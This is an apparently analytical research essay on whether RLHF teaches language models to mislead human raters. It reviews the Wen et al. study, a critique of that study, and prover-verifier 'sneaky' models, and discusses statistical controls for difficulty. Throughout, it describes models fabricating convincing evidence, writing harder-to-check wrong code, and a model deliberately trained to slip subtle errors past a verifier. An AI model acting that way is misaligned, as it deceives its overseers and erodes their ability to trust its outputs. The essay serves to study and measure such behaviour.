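The false positive rate rises from 45% to 65%. The matched-pairs odds ratio, described in the section on stratification, is 35 / 15 = 2.33, with each item paired with itself before and after training. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such tables, divides the squared difference between the two discordant counts by their sum. Here that gives 20² / 50 = 8.0, which is above the significance threshold of 3.84.

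This result depends on more than the two false positive rates. If raters had accepted both answers on 44 items, only the earlier answer on 1, only the later answer on 21 and neither on 34, the rates would still be 45% and 65%, but the odds ratio would be 21 and the test statistic 18.2. A study should therefore publish the four counts as well as the two rates.

The rater effect cancels in the same way only if one person judges both answers. But someone who has already worked through a question may check the second answer better. Wen and colleagues let each rater see a question only once, assigned questions at random, and did not tell raters which policy had written an answer. Two different people therefore judged each pair, and differences in their leniency became noise that makes the estimated effect too small. Suppose half the raters are lenient and half strict, with rater effects of +2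 and −2, and *b* is 1 on an item whose own effect is zero. The true odds ratio is 2.72, but pairs judged by two randomly chosen raters would give 1.57.

### Reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues used two tasks for which they could establish the correct answer. QuALITY consists of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. APPS consists of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

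The researchers started from LLaMA-2-7B for QuALITY and Deepseek-Coder-7B for APPS. They first trained these models to imitate good answers, which gave the "before" policies, and then applied RLHF. For QuALITY they used two reward models. A task-specific one learned from 8,525 judgements of answers and arguments about passages like those in QuALITY, and a general one learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of ChatbotArena, a public website where people choose between two models' replies. APPS had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by writing a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and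 human verdicts (0.49).

They then sampled 250 questions per task and paid people to judge both policies' answers. The raters chose one of five confidence levels, and only confidence above 50% counted as accepting an answer, so "Not sure" counted as a rejection.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| Time per answer | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
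| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, items both policies got wrong | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Odds ratio for the false positive rate | 2.68 | 2.69 | 2.19 |

The odds ratios in the last row are calculated from the published rates, without adjusting for differences between items. If some items are harder to check than others, the odds ratio for a single item is larger than the one shown.

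Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, so nearly all the extra approval must have come from how raters judged the answers. The table allows a rough split of the change in approval between correct and wrong answers, because the approval rate plus the rate of wrong verdicts equals accuracy plus twice the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted. If accuracy on APPS had stayed exactly the same, the share of all programs that were wrong but accepted would have risen by about 14 percentage points, and the share that were correct and accepted would not have changed. Accepted mistakes would then account for the whole gain in approval. With the task-specific reward on QuALITY, the same calculation gives a rise of about 11 points in accepted wrong answers and a fall of about 5 points in accepted correct ones.

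In that last setting, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF. About half the answers were correct, so a rater who ignored the answer and accepted or rejected at random would have been wrong about half the time. Difficulty can reduce raters to guessing, but it does not easily explain why they would do worse than guessing.

### How the sampling affects the numbers

For their sample of 250 questions, Wen and colleagues drew 100 that both policies answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They then weighted each group by its share of the whole dataset to estimate approval, accuracy and rater error. If only one policy was right on 40% of all questions, for example, each of the 50 would count for 0.8% of the total, and each of the other 200 for about 0.3% on average. The 50 questions could then have a large influence on the estimates,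 which makes the approval figures noisier than they would be with a simple random sample of 250.

The false positive rates avoid this problem because they use a single group. But that group has only about 100 questions per setting, because both policies got the other half of the 200 right. The researchers don't report the paired counts, but the two rates they do report limit what those counts can be. In the least favourable case, where raters' verdicts on the two answers differ for as many pairs as the rates allow, McNemar's statistic for 100 pairs would be 6.2, 6.6 and 4.3 for the three columns of the table. All three exceed the 5% threshold of 3.84, but the APPS figure does so only narrowly.

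That calculation treats the pairs as independent, which overstates the evidence when ten people judged all the programs, because one unusually gullible rater could affect many pairs. The researchers therefore also compared each rater's error rate on the two policies' answers, which removes differences between raters instead of differences between items. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters, and paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last p-value is for APPS, again the statistically weakest result. A regression with item and rater effects would be better than either test because it would remove both at once.

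Rater effort could also differ between the two sets of answers, because raters might tire of the later policy's longer or denser answers and check them less carefully. On APPS, raters instead spent more time on programs from after RLHF, averaging 558 seconds against 540 for programs from before, and they wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both policies. The QuALITY result is less informative, because raters who always run out of time might still pay more attention to one policy's answers than to the other's. A 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so nobody could read it all in the time allowed.

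The researchers hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for APPS, gave them ten practice items, and dropped those who worked carelessly, cheated or simply agreed with the model. This screening probably made the raters harder to fool than typical annotators, at least before RLHF.

### Why only items that both policies got wrong

As with the lenient rater earlier, the false positive rate can rise just because a policy stops making obvious errors. Suppose a policy gives 100 wrong answers, 40 with obvious errors and 60 with subtle ones. Raters accept 20% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones, which is 8 + 36 = 44 answers. Training then makes 30 of the obviously wrong answers correct and changes nothing else. Raters now accept 2 + 36 = 38 of the 70 remaining wrong answers, so the false positive rate rises from 44% to 54%.

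| | Wrong answers | Accepted by raters | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, all errors | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| After training, all errors | 70 | 38 | 54.3% |
| Before training, only the 70 items still wrong later | 70 | 38 | 54.3% |

A researcher who compared all errors before training with all errors after it would wrongly conclude that the policy had learned to mislead, although no answer became more convincing. On the 70 items that both policies got wrong, the rate is 54.3% before and after training, which correctly shows no change.

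Wen and colleagues computed their false positive rates only on such items, so correction of easy mistakes cannot explain the rises in this simple way. This is a strength that many before-and-after comparisons lack.

The restriction also removes some of the evidence a researcher might want. Optimised misleading can work by disguising errors on the same items or by moving errors to items that raters cannot check. The invented Policy B from earlier sections does the second. Suppose raters accept 60% of wrong answers to uncheckable items and 10% of wrong answers to checkable ones, however the policy writes them. Going from Policy A to Policy B then raises the overall false positive rate from 41% to 48%, because more errors fall on uncheckable items. But the rate on any item that both policies get wrong stays the same, so the same-item comparison would show no change. Wen and colleagues' comparison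 therefore detects only disguise, and researchers studying relocation need the stratified methods instead.

### When the answers differ but the item does not

The item effect covers only the item's fixed properties. Each policy writes its own answer, and a wrong answer written after training may be harder to catch because it contains a different kind of mistake.

In the example above, each slip belonged to a particular item, so fixing it removed that item from the comparison. Real slips often vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose instead that on every item the policy has a 24% chance of making a slip and a 36% chance of making a subtle error, and otherwise answers correctly. Honest training cuts slips to 6% and leaves subtle errors at 36%. On items that both policies get wrong, raters accept 44% of the earlier answers and 54.3% of the later ones. The false positive rate rises by exactly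 as much as it did without the restriction to these items.

Training affects which answers are wrong, so requiring the later answer to be wrong selects on an outcome of training and can pick out different kinds of failure before and after. To check whether this happened, researchers could collect many answers to each question from the model before and after training and sort the wrong ones by type of mistake.

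This explanation fits Wen and colleagues' results poorly, because accuracy hardly changed in their study, whereas honest training in the example raises it from 40% to 58%. A general gain in capability, for example, could still have turned the policy's slips into subtler errors without making more answers correct.

This effect could be large for programs. A program counts as wrong whether it fails one of 34 tests or all of them. If a rater tries three tests chosen at random, a program that passes 30% of all possible tests will pass all three about 3% of the time, and a program that passes 90% will do so 73% of the time. A policy that got steadily closer to solving a problem, but didn't solve it, would therefore look much more misleading than before. However, Wen and colleagues print four pairs of wrong programs as illustrations, and the program written after training passed more of the official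 tests in two pairs and fewer in the other two. In one pair, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test, while the one written after training passed only 26.8% but passed every test the rater wrote. These are selected examples, but the change in that pair is hard to describe as progress.

After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more branching, so raters had trouble following the logic and resorted to running a few tests. The later programs were also less likely to contain the out-of-bounds errors that raters tended to look for first. On QuALITY, the policy made up evidence both before and after training, but raters found the later fabrications more convincing. In one case, the earlier argument defended one option and then the other, while the later one stuck to a single wrong answer.

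*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar change in wording on three benchmarks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted became more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). This supports the idea that RLHF changes how a policy writes, but it is weaker evidence for misleading in the sense used here, because the researchers counted types of language, not errors that raters missed.

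### A policy trained on correct answers

Comparing answers to the same question controls for differences between questions but not for the training procedure, which could make errors more convincing for reasons unrelated to raters. Wen and colleagues tested this by training additional policies with the same method, rewarding them only for choosing the correct answer on QuALITY or passing every test on APPS. People then judged these policies on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did for the RLHF policies.

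On APPS, this is good evidence that the reward mattered. Raters also became more confident and better calibrated when judging the correctness-trained policy's programs, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

The result for QuALITY is harder to interpret. The reward depended only on which option the policy chose, so training did not encourage good arguments. The policy's arguments were often unconvincing, and many raters chose "not sure", which counted as a rejection. Any reward for arguments, even one that favored honesty, might have raised acceptance of wrong answers compared with this policy. A fairer control would have rewarded correct choices supported by accurate quotations.

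The control also changes which items are compared. If a policy has learned to answer more questions correctly, there are fewer items that both it and the starting policy got wrong, and these may be harder than the items in the main comparison. Restricting the analysis to items that all the policies got wrong would solve this, but it would leave at most about 64 of the 160 questions.

### The missing stories

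Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran the study's code for QuALITY with the general reward and also found that the reward rose and accuracy did not. But after training, the policy gave the same letter as its answer to about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced this to the preprocessing code, which cut every story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full story, the cut story and the question, and asked whether the cut story contained enough to determine the answer. It judged the cut story insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. As a check, GPT-4o also answered each question from the full story, and was right on 95% of training questions and 92% of validation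 questions.

The reward model had even less information. Its input was the question, the two options and the policy's argument, with no part of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was right. Wen and colleagues' own list of training inputs also includes no passage for the reward model, but they do not discuss the omission or mention that the policy's passages were cut.

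These conditions left accuracy little room to improve. If 13.6% of questions are answerable and the policy guesses on the rest, its accuracy can reach at most about 57%, and it started at about 52%. Any large gain in approval therefore had to come from the way it argued. The limit may be somewhat higher, because GPT-4o was asked whether the cut story settled the answer unambiguously, and partial clues can sometimes help a policy guess correctly.

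Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing LLaMA-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B because the older model cannot process such long texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that match the story word for word from those that do not. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

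### What the critique establishes

The rerun shows that when the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, RLHF on this task mostly trains the policy to answer correctly. It does not show that the policy misleads people any less on the questions it still gets wrong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had no human raters, so they could not measure a false positive rate. They also reran only one of the three settings, which they attributed partly to computing demands, since each run occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

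They also changed several things at once, and their follow-up experiment complicates the explanation. They cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new policy model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing stories alone were therefore not enough to produce the original pattern, and something about the older model or the old instructions must have contributed. This conflicts with the claim elsewhere in the critique that the pattern was due entirely to the missing information. Their definition of the pattern also requires accuracy to fall, so it excludes a policy that gains reward while its accuracy stays flat, even though that is what misleading raters would look like.

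Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025). They describe the study as a model organism, meaning a system built to have a particular flaw so that researchers can study it. They say they deliberately built flaws into the reward but did not ask the model to mislead human raters, whether through the training data, the prompts or the reward. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long article.

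This defence is reasonable as far as intent goes, but it narrows the original claim. The paper presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, which a reader would not expect to withhold the text that the questions are about. Hiding the story also differs from giving people too little time, because a hurried person can still look up a quotation. The reply cites earlier studies of human judges as precedents, but those judges had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The raters who produced the false positive rates also had the full passage on their screens.

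The policy and the raters saw different material, which separated two kinds of difficulty that normally go together. For the policy, nearly every question was close to impossible, however simple it would have been with the story in view. For a rater, difficulty depended on how quickly the relevant lines could be found. A policy that always answers B is wrong whenever the correct option is A, regardless of how hard the question is. In this part of the study, difficulty could therefore hardly have caused errors to concentrate on the questions that raters check badly. The experiment is unusually free of the confound because the policy could hardly do its task, which also makes it a poor guide to models that can.

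The comparison on APPS is less affected. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code for reasons unrelated to raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that this explains most of the effect. If the correctness-trained policy ran under the same limits, its much smaller rise in false positives also suggests that they are not the main cause. The APPS result is therefore better evidence than either QuALITY result that training taught the model to mislead raters, even though it rests on only ten raters and has the weakest statistics.

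Repeating the human study with full stories would settle much of the disagreement about QuALITY, but it would need more questions than the original. If one policy answers 72% of questions correctly, at most 28% can have been missed by both policies. Finding 100 questions that both missed would therefore take at least 360 questions, or about 700 if the two policies' errors were unrelated.

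## What other causes remain once difficulty is matched?

When two policies answer the same questions, the questions cannot explain why raters miss more of one policy's errors, but the policies still differ. One may be more capable, write less readably, or have had less useful training on tasks that raters struggle to check. Any of these can make raters miss more errors, or concentrate errors where raters cannot check, even when difficulty is matched and neither policy was optimised against raters.

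### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* compared how often model verifiers reject wrong answers from weak and strong models. The researchers kept only the problems that all 15 models got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each model, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results, so every model's errors came from the same problems in the same proportions.

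In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The odds ratio is about 10.4, compared with 2.2 to 2.7 in Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

One problem is to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random will pick numbers with an even sum, which is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then counted an odd-sum case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, reasoned consistently from there, and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated this mistake in its verdict and accepted the answer. Qwen2.5-72B could solve the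 problem, so the problem's difficulty does not explain why it missed GPT-4o's error.

The researchers think that weak models make surface slips, which are easy to spot, while strong models make an early mistake and then build a coherent argument on it. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. Stronger models' wrong answers contained fewer of these slips.

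This confirms that slips become rarer, but not that they cause verifiers to reject answers. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 20% of wrong answers that contain a slip and 90% of those that don't. Slips would then have to appear in 83% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and only 10% of Qwen3-32B's to produce the two false positive rates above. If the real difference is smaller, something else must also be making the stronger model's errors harder to detect.

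One possible cause is that the models belong to the same family. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and Lu and colleagues found that strong verifiers accept more wrong answers from models in their own family. Some of the 51-point gap may therefore be unrelated to strength. Shared family can't explain the whole trend, which also appears with verifiers from other families.

The trend also persisted with more careful checking, both when the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging the answer and when they used two verifiers that reason at length. If human raters behave similarly, a company that tested successive releases of its model on the same questions could find raters missing a growing share of the errors, even if it had never trained the model on ratings.

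### Finding a comparison policy of equal capability

Capability may not account for the whole difference between the models in that study. All 15 were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests, and developers often use human or model ratings at this stage. The stronger models may have had more of this training, or responded to it more. If so, part of the fall from 68% to 17% could have come from models learning to mislead raters during this training.

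To isolate the effect of capability, a researcher needs a policy that is as accurate as the RLHF policy but has had no approval-based training. One way to get one is to train a larger pretrained model only to imitate worked solutions written by people. If raters miss its errors as often as the RLHF policy's on the same items, capability is a sufficient explanation. If they miss the RLHF policy's errors more often, something else must explain the difference.

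Matching two policies on overall accuracy controls only weakly for difficulty. One could get nearly all the algebra right and little of the geometry, the other could do the reverse, and both would score 50%. Matching pass rates within each topic and difficulty group, using many attempts per item, works better. Even then, on items both policies fail, one policy's wrong answers may be closer to correct than the other's. For programs, researchers can check this by comparing the share of official tests that each policy's wrong programs pass.

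The matched policy should also write its answers in roughly the same format. A pretrained model that gives two-line answers shows the rater less reasoning than a policy that writes a page, which could raise or lower the false positive rate.

### Training on correct answers can make solutions harder to read

Training the starting model on correct answers also involves no raters, but it can itself make solutions harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this with a model from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can follow a solution and spot any errors in it.

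The model started with light training on mathematical texts, including human-written solutions. Kirchner and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, with rewards from an automatic grader that checked only the final answer. Accuracy rose substantially. The solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

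To measure the effect on people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. The solutions came from the starting model, the model at two points during the correctness training, and other policies in the study. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each policy, worked for at most four hours, and received no feedback. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

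Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, making "nearly twice as many errors" according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The decline was largest on questions that the model could not reliably solve.

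The training involved no raters, yet afterwards people judged solutions less accurately, especially on the questions where the policy was most likely to be wrong. Comparing the model before and after training would therefore show a new excess of checking failures on hard items, which a researcher could easily mistake for a sign that the model had been optimised to mislead. According to OpenAI, the models had undergone "no extensive post-training", so earlier approval-based training is an unlikely explanation.

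The result is weaker evidence about uncaught errors than it first appears, because the contractors' accuracy combines two kinds of mistake. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and before training the contractors reject 15% of correct solutions and accept 15% of incorrect ones. After training, their overall error rate rises from 15% to 28%. If they still reject 15% of correct solutions, their false positive rate has risen to 41%. But they may instead be rejecting more correct solutions, since a reader who cannot follow a solution may well reject it. If that is the only change, their false positive rate is still 15%, and they miss no more errors than before.

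The instructions make the second possibility more likely. Kirchner and colleagues asked contractors to judge the solution rather than its final answer, but the automatic grader checked only the final answer. A contractor who rejected a garbled solution that ended in the right number was arguably following the instructions, yet the study would count the rejection as a mistake.

### Whether accuracy and legibility have to conflict

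Kirchner and colleagues also tried to keep the solutions legible. They trained a small verifier to predict which solutions were correct, then trained the large model in two roles. In both roles, the model earned reward for solutions that the verifier found convincing, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. They repeated this over several rounds, training a new verifier each time on solutions that included the latest sneaky ones.

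The helpful model gained about half as much accuracy as the model rewarded only for correct answers, and contractors judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. At least on grade-school mathematics, then, a model can become more accurate without its solutions becoming harder for people to check. This suggests that the legibility loss came from rewarding only the final answer, not from greater capability as such.

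The sneaky model is a useful reference because its developers deliberately trained it to mislead a verifier. One of its later solutions works out what two people pay for paint to cover rooms totalling 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet per gallon. It gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and, with no further mistakes, concludes that each person pays $100 instead of $75. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes or irrelevant remarks. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low, so the flaws became fewer and more isolated.

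Human contractors also became worse at judging these solutions, but this evidence comes from a flawed pilot study of only ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

The paint solution and GPT-4o's answer about prime numbers both contain one mistake followed by orderly reasoning. The sneaky model learned to write this way because it earned reward for convincing a verifier, but stronger models may do so just because they make fewer mistakes. Subtle errors are therefore not enough to show that training taught a policy to mislead.

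*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models to try to avoid the loss of accuracy. A solver is trained only for correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained for both purposes reached only 22.3%. The 22.3% may overstate the conflict between accuracy and checkability, since Kim and Lee suggest that the single model did worse because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

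The paper did not test legibility with people. It reports that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging but doesn't show that a rater would catch more errors.

Translation could help researchers study how models mislead raters, because it changes the explanation while keeping the answer. A researcher could have one translator rewrite the explanations for wrong answers from the policies before and after RLHF, then show raters both the originals and the rewritten versions. If raters miss more of the later policy's errors only in the originals, the cause is probably how that policy writes. If they also miss more of them in the rewritten versions, the cause is more likely the kind of mistake it makes.

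A translator for this purpose would need different training from Kim and Lee's. They note in their proof that when the solver's answer is wrong, the translator is effectively trying to trick the verifier into accepting it. A researcher would instead want a translator that preserves the solver's mistakes and does not try to persuade.

### Separating capability, legibility and approval

A study can estimate these contributions by comparing four policies. In this invented example, the researcher measures false positive rates on items that all four policies got wrong:

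| Policy | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 30% |
| Larger model, trained only to imitate human solutions | 55% | 42% |
| Starting model trained on correct answers | 55% | 47% |
| Starting model trained with RLHF | 55% | 65% |

A researcher who compared only the starting model and the RLHF policy would see the share of errors that raters miss rise by 35 points. The share is 12 points higher for the larger model than for the starting model, which is an estimate of the effect of greater capability alone. Training on correct answers adds another 5 points, perhaps because the solutions became harder to follow. The share is 18 points higher for the RLHF policy than for the policy trained on correct answers.

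Whether to subtract the 5 points is debatable. Raters tend to dislike unreadable answers, so RLHF may preserve legibility that training on correct answers destroys. In that case the larger model is the better comparison, and the excess is 23 points. The illegible policy could also have a lower false positive rate than the larger model, if raters reject whatever they cannot follow. If its rate were 35% instead of 47%, comparing RLHF with it would give an excess of 30 points, 7 of them from raters' distrust of unreadable solutions. Wen and colleagues' correctness-trained policy for QuALITY has a similar problem, since its weak arguments often led raters to choose "not sure".

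A policy trained on correct answers may also become much more accurate than the RLHF policy. The researcher can save copies during training and use the one whose accuracy matches the RLHF policy's. Kirchner and colleagues mention that they could have stopped training earlier to get a more legible model, but knew of no principled rule for when to stop. Matching accuracy gives a rule for this comparison, but not for choosing a model to release.

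Comparing four policies also leaves fewer items that all of them got wrong. With the accuracies in the table, there could be at most 450 such items out of 1,000, and only about 55 if the policies' errors were unrelated. A regression with an effect for each item can also use the items that only two or three policies got wrong. The study should still report the result for the items all four got wrong, because the regression assumes that each policy's effect is the same on every item.

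### Tasks that training cannot score

Verifiability can also affect how well a policy learns. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. When these hold, a model can make many training attempts and learn from each. Wei expects AI to develop a "jagged edge", with much better performance on verifiable tasks than on others.

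Suppose a pretrained model gets 50% of both checkable and uncheckable items wrong, and the developer then trains it with automatic grading, which is available only for the checkable ones. Errors fall to 20% on checkable items and, because some of the improvement carries over, to 45% on uncheckable ones. The odds ratio rises from 1 to 3.3, compared with 3.8 for the invented Policy B. Training has produced an excess of errors on uncheckable items without any rater taking part, even though the two sets of items were equally difficult at the start.

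Whether matching on difficulty removes this excess depends on where the difficulty scores come from. If they come from models that had the same automatically graded training, those models will also do worse on uncheckable items, so the items will count as harder and the matched comparison will show little or no gap. Scores from pretrained models or from people will leave the gap in place. The best scores for removing the excess would come from models trained on automatically graded tasks but never on ratings.

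RLHF can leave a similar gap without training a policy to mislead. If a policy has accuracy *a*, and raters accept a share *t* of its correct answers and *f* of its wrong ones, its approval rate is *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*. One extra percentage point of accuracy therefore raises approval by *t* − *f* points. Suppose raters accept 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones on checkable items, but 70% and 60% on uncheckable ones. An extra point of accuracy then raises approval by 0.85 points on checkable items and only 0.1 on uncheckable ones, so training does much less to reduce errors on uncheckable items, even if *f* never changes. Optimised misleading, by contrast, involves raising *f* or moving errors to where *f* is already high.

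Wei's essay presents an argument without measurements, and its main evidence has a selection problem. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of these are easy to verify, but he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. A collection with few hard-to-verify tasks can't show how much worse models do on them. Poor performance on such tasks is also hard to establish, because graders have the same trouble checking answers as the raters did. Pass-or-fail grades may exaggerate the gap too, if models are getting closer to acceptable work without yet producing it.

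Wang's arithmetic experiment is more direct evidence that a poor training signal can limit accuracy, since the larger policy improved only when the reward was true correctness. But the experiment compared two rewards on one kind of task rather than comparing checkable tasks with uncheckable ones.

A task that is verifiable in Wei's sense is also not always one that a rater can check. A developer with the answer key to a mathematics contest can grade millions of attempts, while a rater without the key may be unable to check even one. In one of Wei's examples, any layperson can quickly tell whether a website works, but a developer may struggle to automate that judgement. These mismatches help separate the explanations. If errors are common on tasks that raters check easily but developers cannot grade automatically, a missing training signal is a more plausible cause than raters failing to notice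 errors.

The cleanest test is to hold some tasks out of training. A developer could train one copy of a policy with ratings on algebra and another on geometry, including checkable and uncheckable items in both topics. Each topic then serves once as the trained topic and once as the held-out one, which removes differences between the topics. These are invented average error rates for items of equal difficulty:

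| Items | Held out of training | Trained on ratings, missing signal only | Trained on ratings, errors moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Uncheckable | 45% | 45% | 55% |

Both versions of the trained policy make errors much more often on uncheckable items. If a missing signal is the only cause, training on these items leaves the error rate where it would have been without that training. An error rate of 55% would mean that training on ratings had made the policy worse at these items, which a missing signal cannot explain. The held-out error rate is a better baseline than the error rate before training because it already includes any improvement that carries over from the trained topic.

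An unchanged error rate does not rule out disguise, because the policy could make the same number of errors but write them more convincingly. Raters still need to judge the wrong answers from both copies to test for this. Researchers outside the company usually can't run this experiment on a released model because they don't know which tasks its training included.

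## Can controlling for difficulty hide real misleading?

Adjusting for difficulty can hide a real effect of training on ratings, just as noisy difficulty scores, missing training signals and differences in capability can make an honest policy look as if it exploits its raters. The adjustment can miss the effect if the policy misleads raters only on hard items, if training changes the difficulty score itself, if the analysis drops items because of how models answered them, or if error rates are already too high to rise further.

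### Misleading only on hard items

The causal diagrams so far have arrows from difficulty to error and to uncheckability. Difficulty may also affect how strongly training on ratings pushes a policy towards misleading. The diagram would show this as an arrow from difficulty to the link between training and the policy's errors, with that link weak on easy items and strong on hard ones.

The approval formula, *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*, gives a reason to expect this. If more convincing wrong answers raise the false positive rate *f* by 30 points, approval rises by 30 × (1 − *a*) points, where *a* is the chance that the policy solves the item. The gain is 1.5 points on an item that the policy solves 95% of the time and 27 points, or 18 times as much, on an item that it solves 10% of the time.

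Suppose a Policy C errs like the honest Policy A on easy items and like Policy B on hard ones, and we test it on 900 easy items and 100 hard ones.

| Items | Uncheckable items wrong | Checkable items wrong | Odds ratio | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 180 (10%) | 72 of 720 (10%) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hard | 42 of 70 (60%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 4.13 | 9.2 |
| Combined (Mantel-Haenszel) | | | 1.46 | 2.7 |

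The combined statistic is below the usual threshold of 3.84, so a researcher who reported only the last row would find no significant evidence of misleading, even though the statistic for the hard items alone is well above the threshold. Averaging the differences in error rates has the same problem, because a gap of 33 points on a tenth of the test becomes 3.3 points overall.

The remedy is to report each difficulty stratum separately and to say in advance that the hardest one matters most. Without that commitment, a researcher who checks ten strata has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if the policy is honest. Leftover confounding also tends to be worst in the hardest stratum, so a gap there is more convincing if it remains when the tasks are split into finer difficulty groups and was absent before training.

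### A difficulty score that training changes

If RLHF makes answers longer or denser, raters may miss more errors as a result. Length would then be a mediator, a variable through which training affects missed errors. If a researcher estimates difficulty from answer length, comparing only answers with the same difficulty score holds length fixed, which removes the effect the researcher is looking for.

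In this invented example, length affects whether raters accept wrong answers, and RLHF changes only length:

| Wrong answers | Accepted before RLHF | Accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Long | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All | 36 of 100 (36%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

RLHF raised the false positive rate by 18 points. A researcher who assumes that long answers come from hard items would find no change in the rate among either long or short answers, and would wrongly conclude that difficulty explains the whole rise.

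Epidemiologists call this mistake overadjustment. In a simulation of 1,000 cases in *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021), a one-unit increase in the cause went with an increase of 3.97 in the outcome. Adding a variable that the mediator had influenced to the regression reduced the estimate to 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Regression and Causality* (2020) advises leaving out mediators and anything they influence when estimating a total effect. The mistake is still common. *Not always towards the null* cites a review of studies with several risk factors, in which about seven in ten adjusted every factor for all the others, a practice prone to overadjustment.

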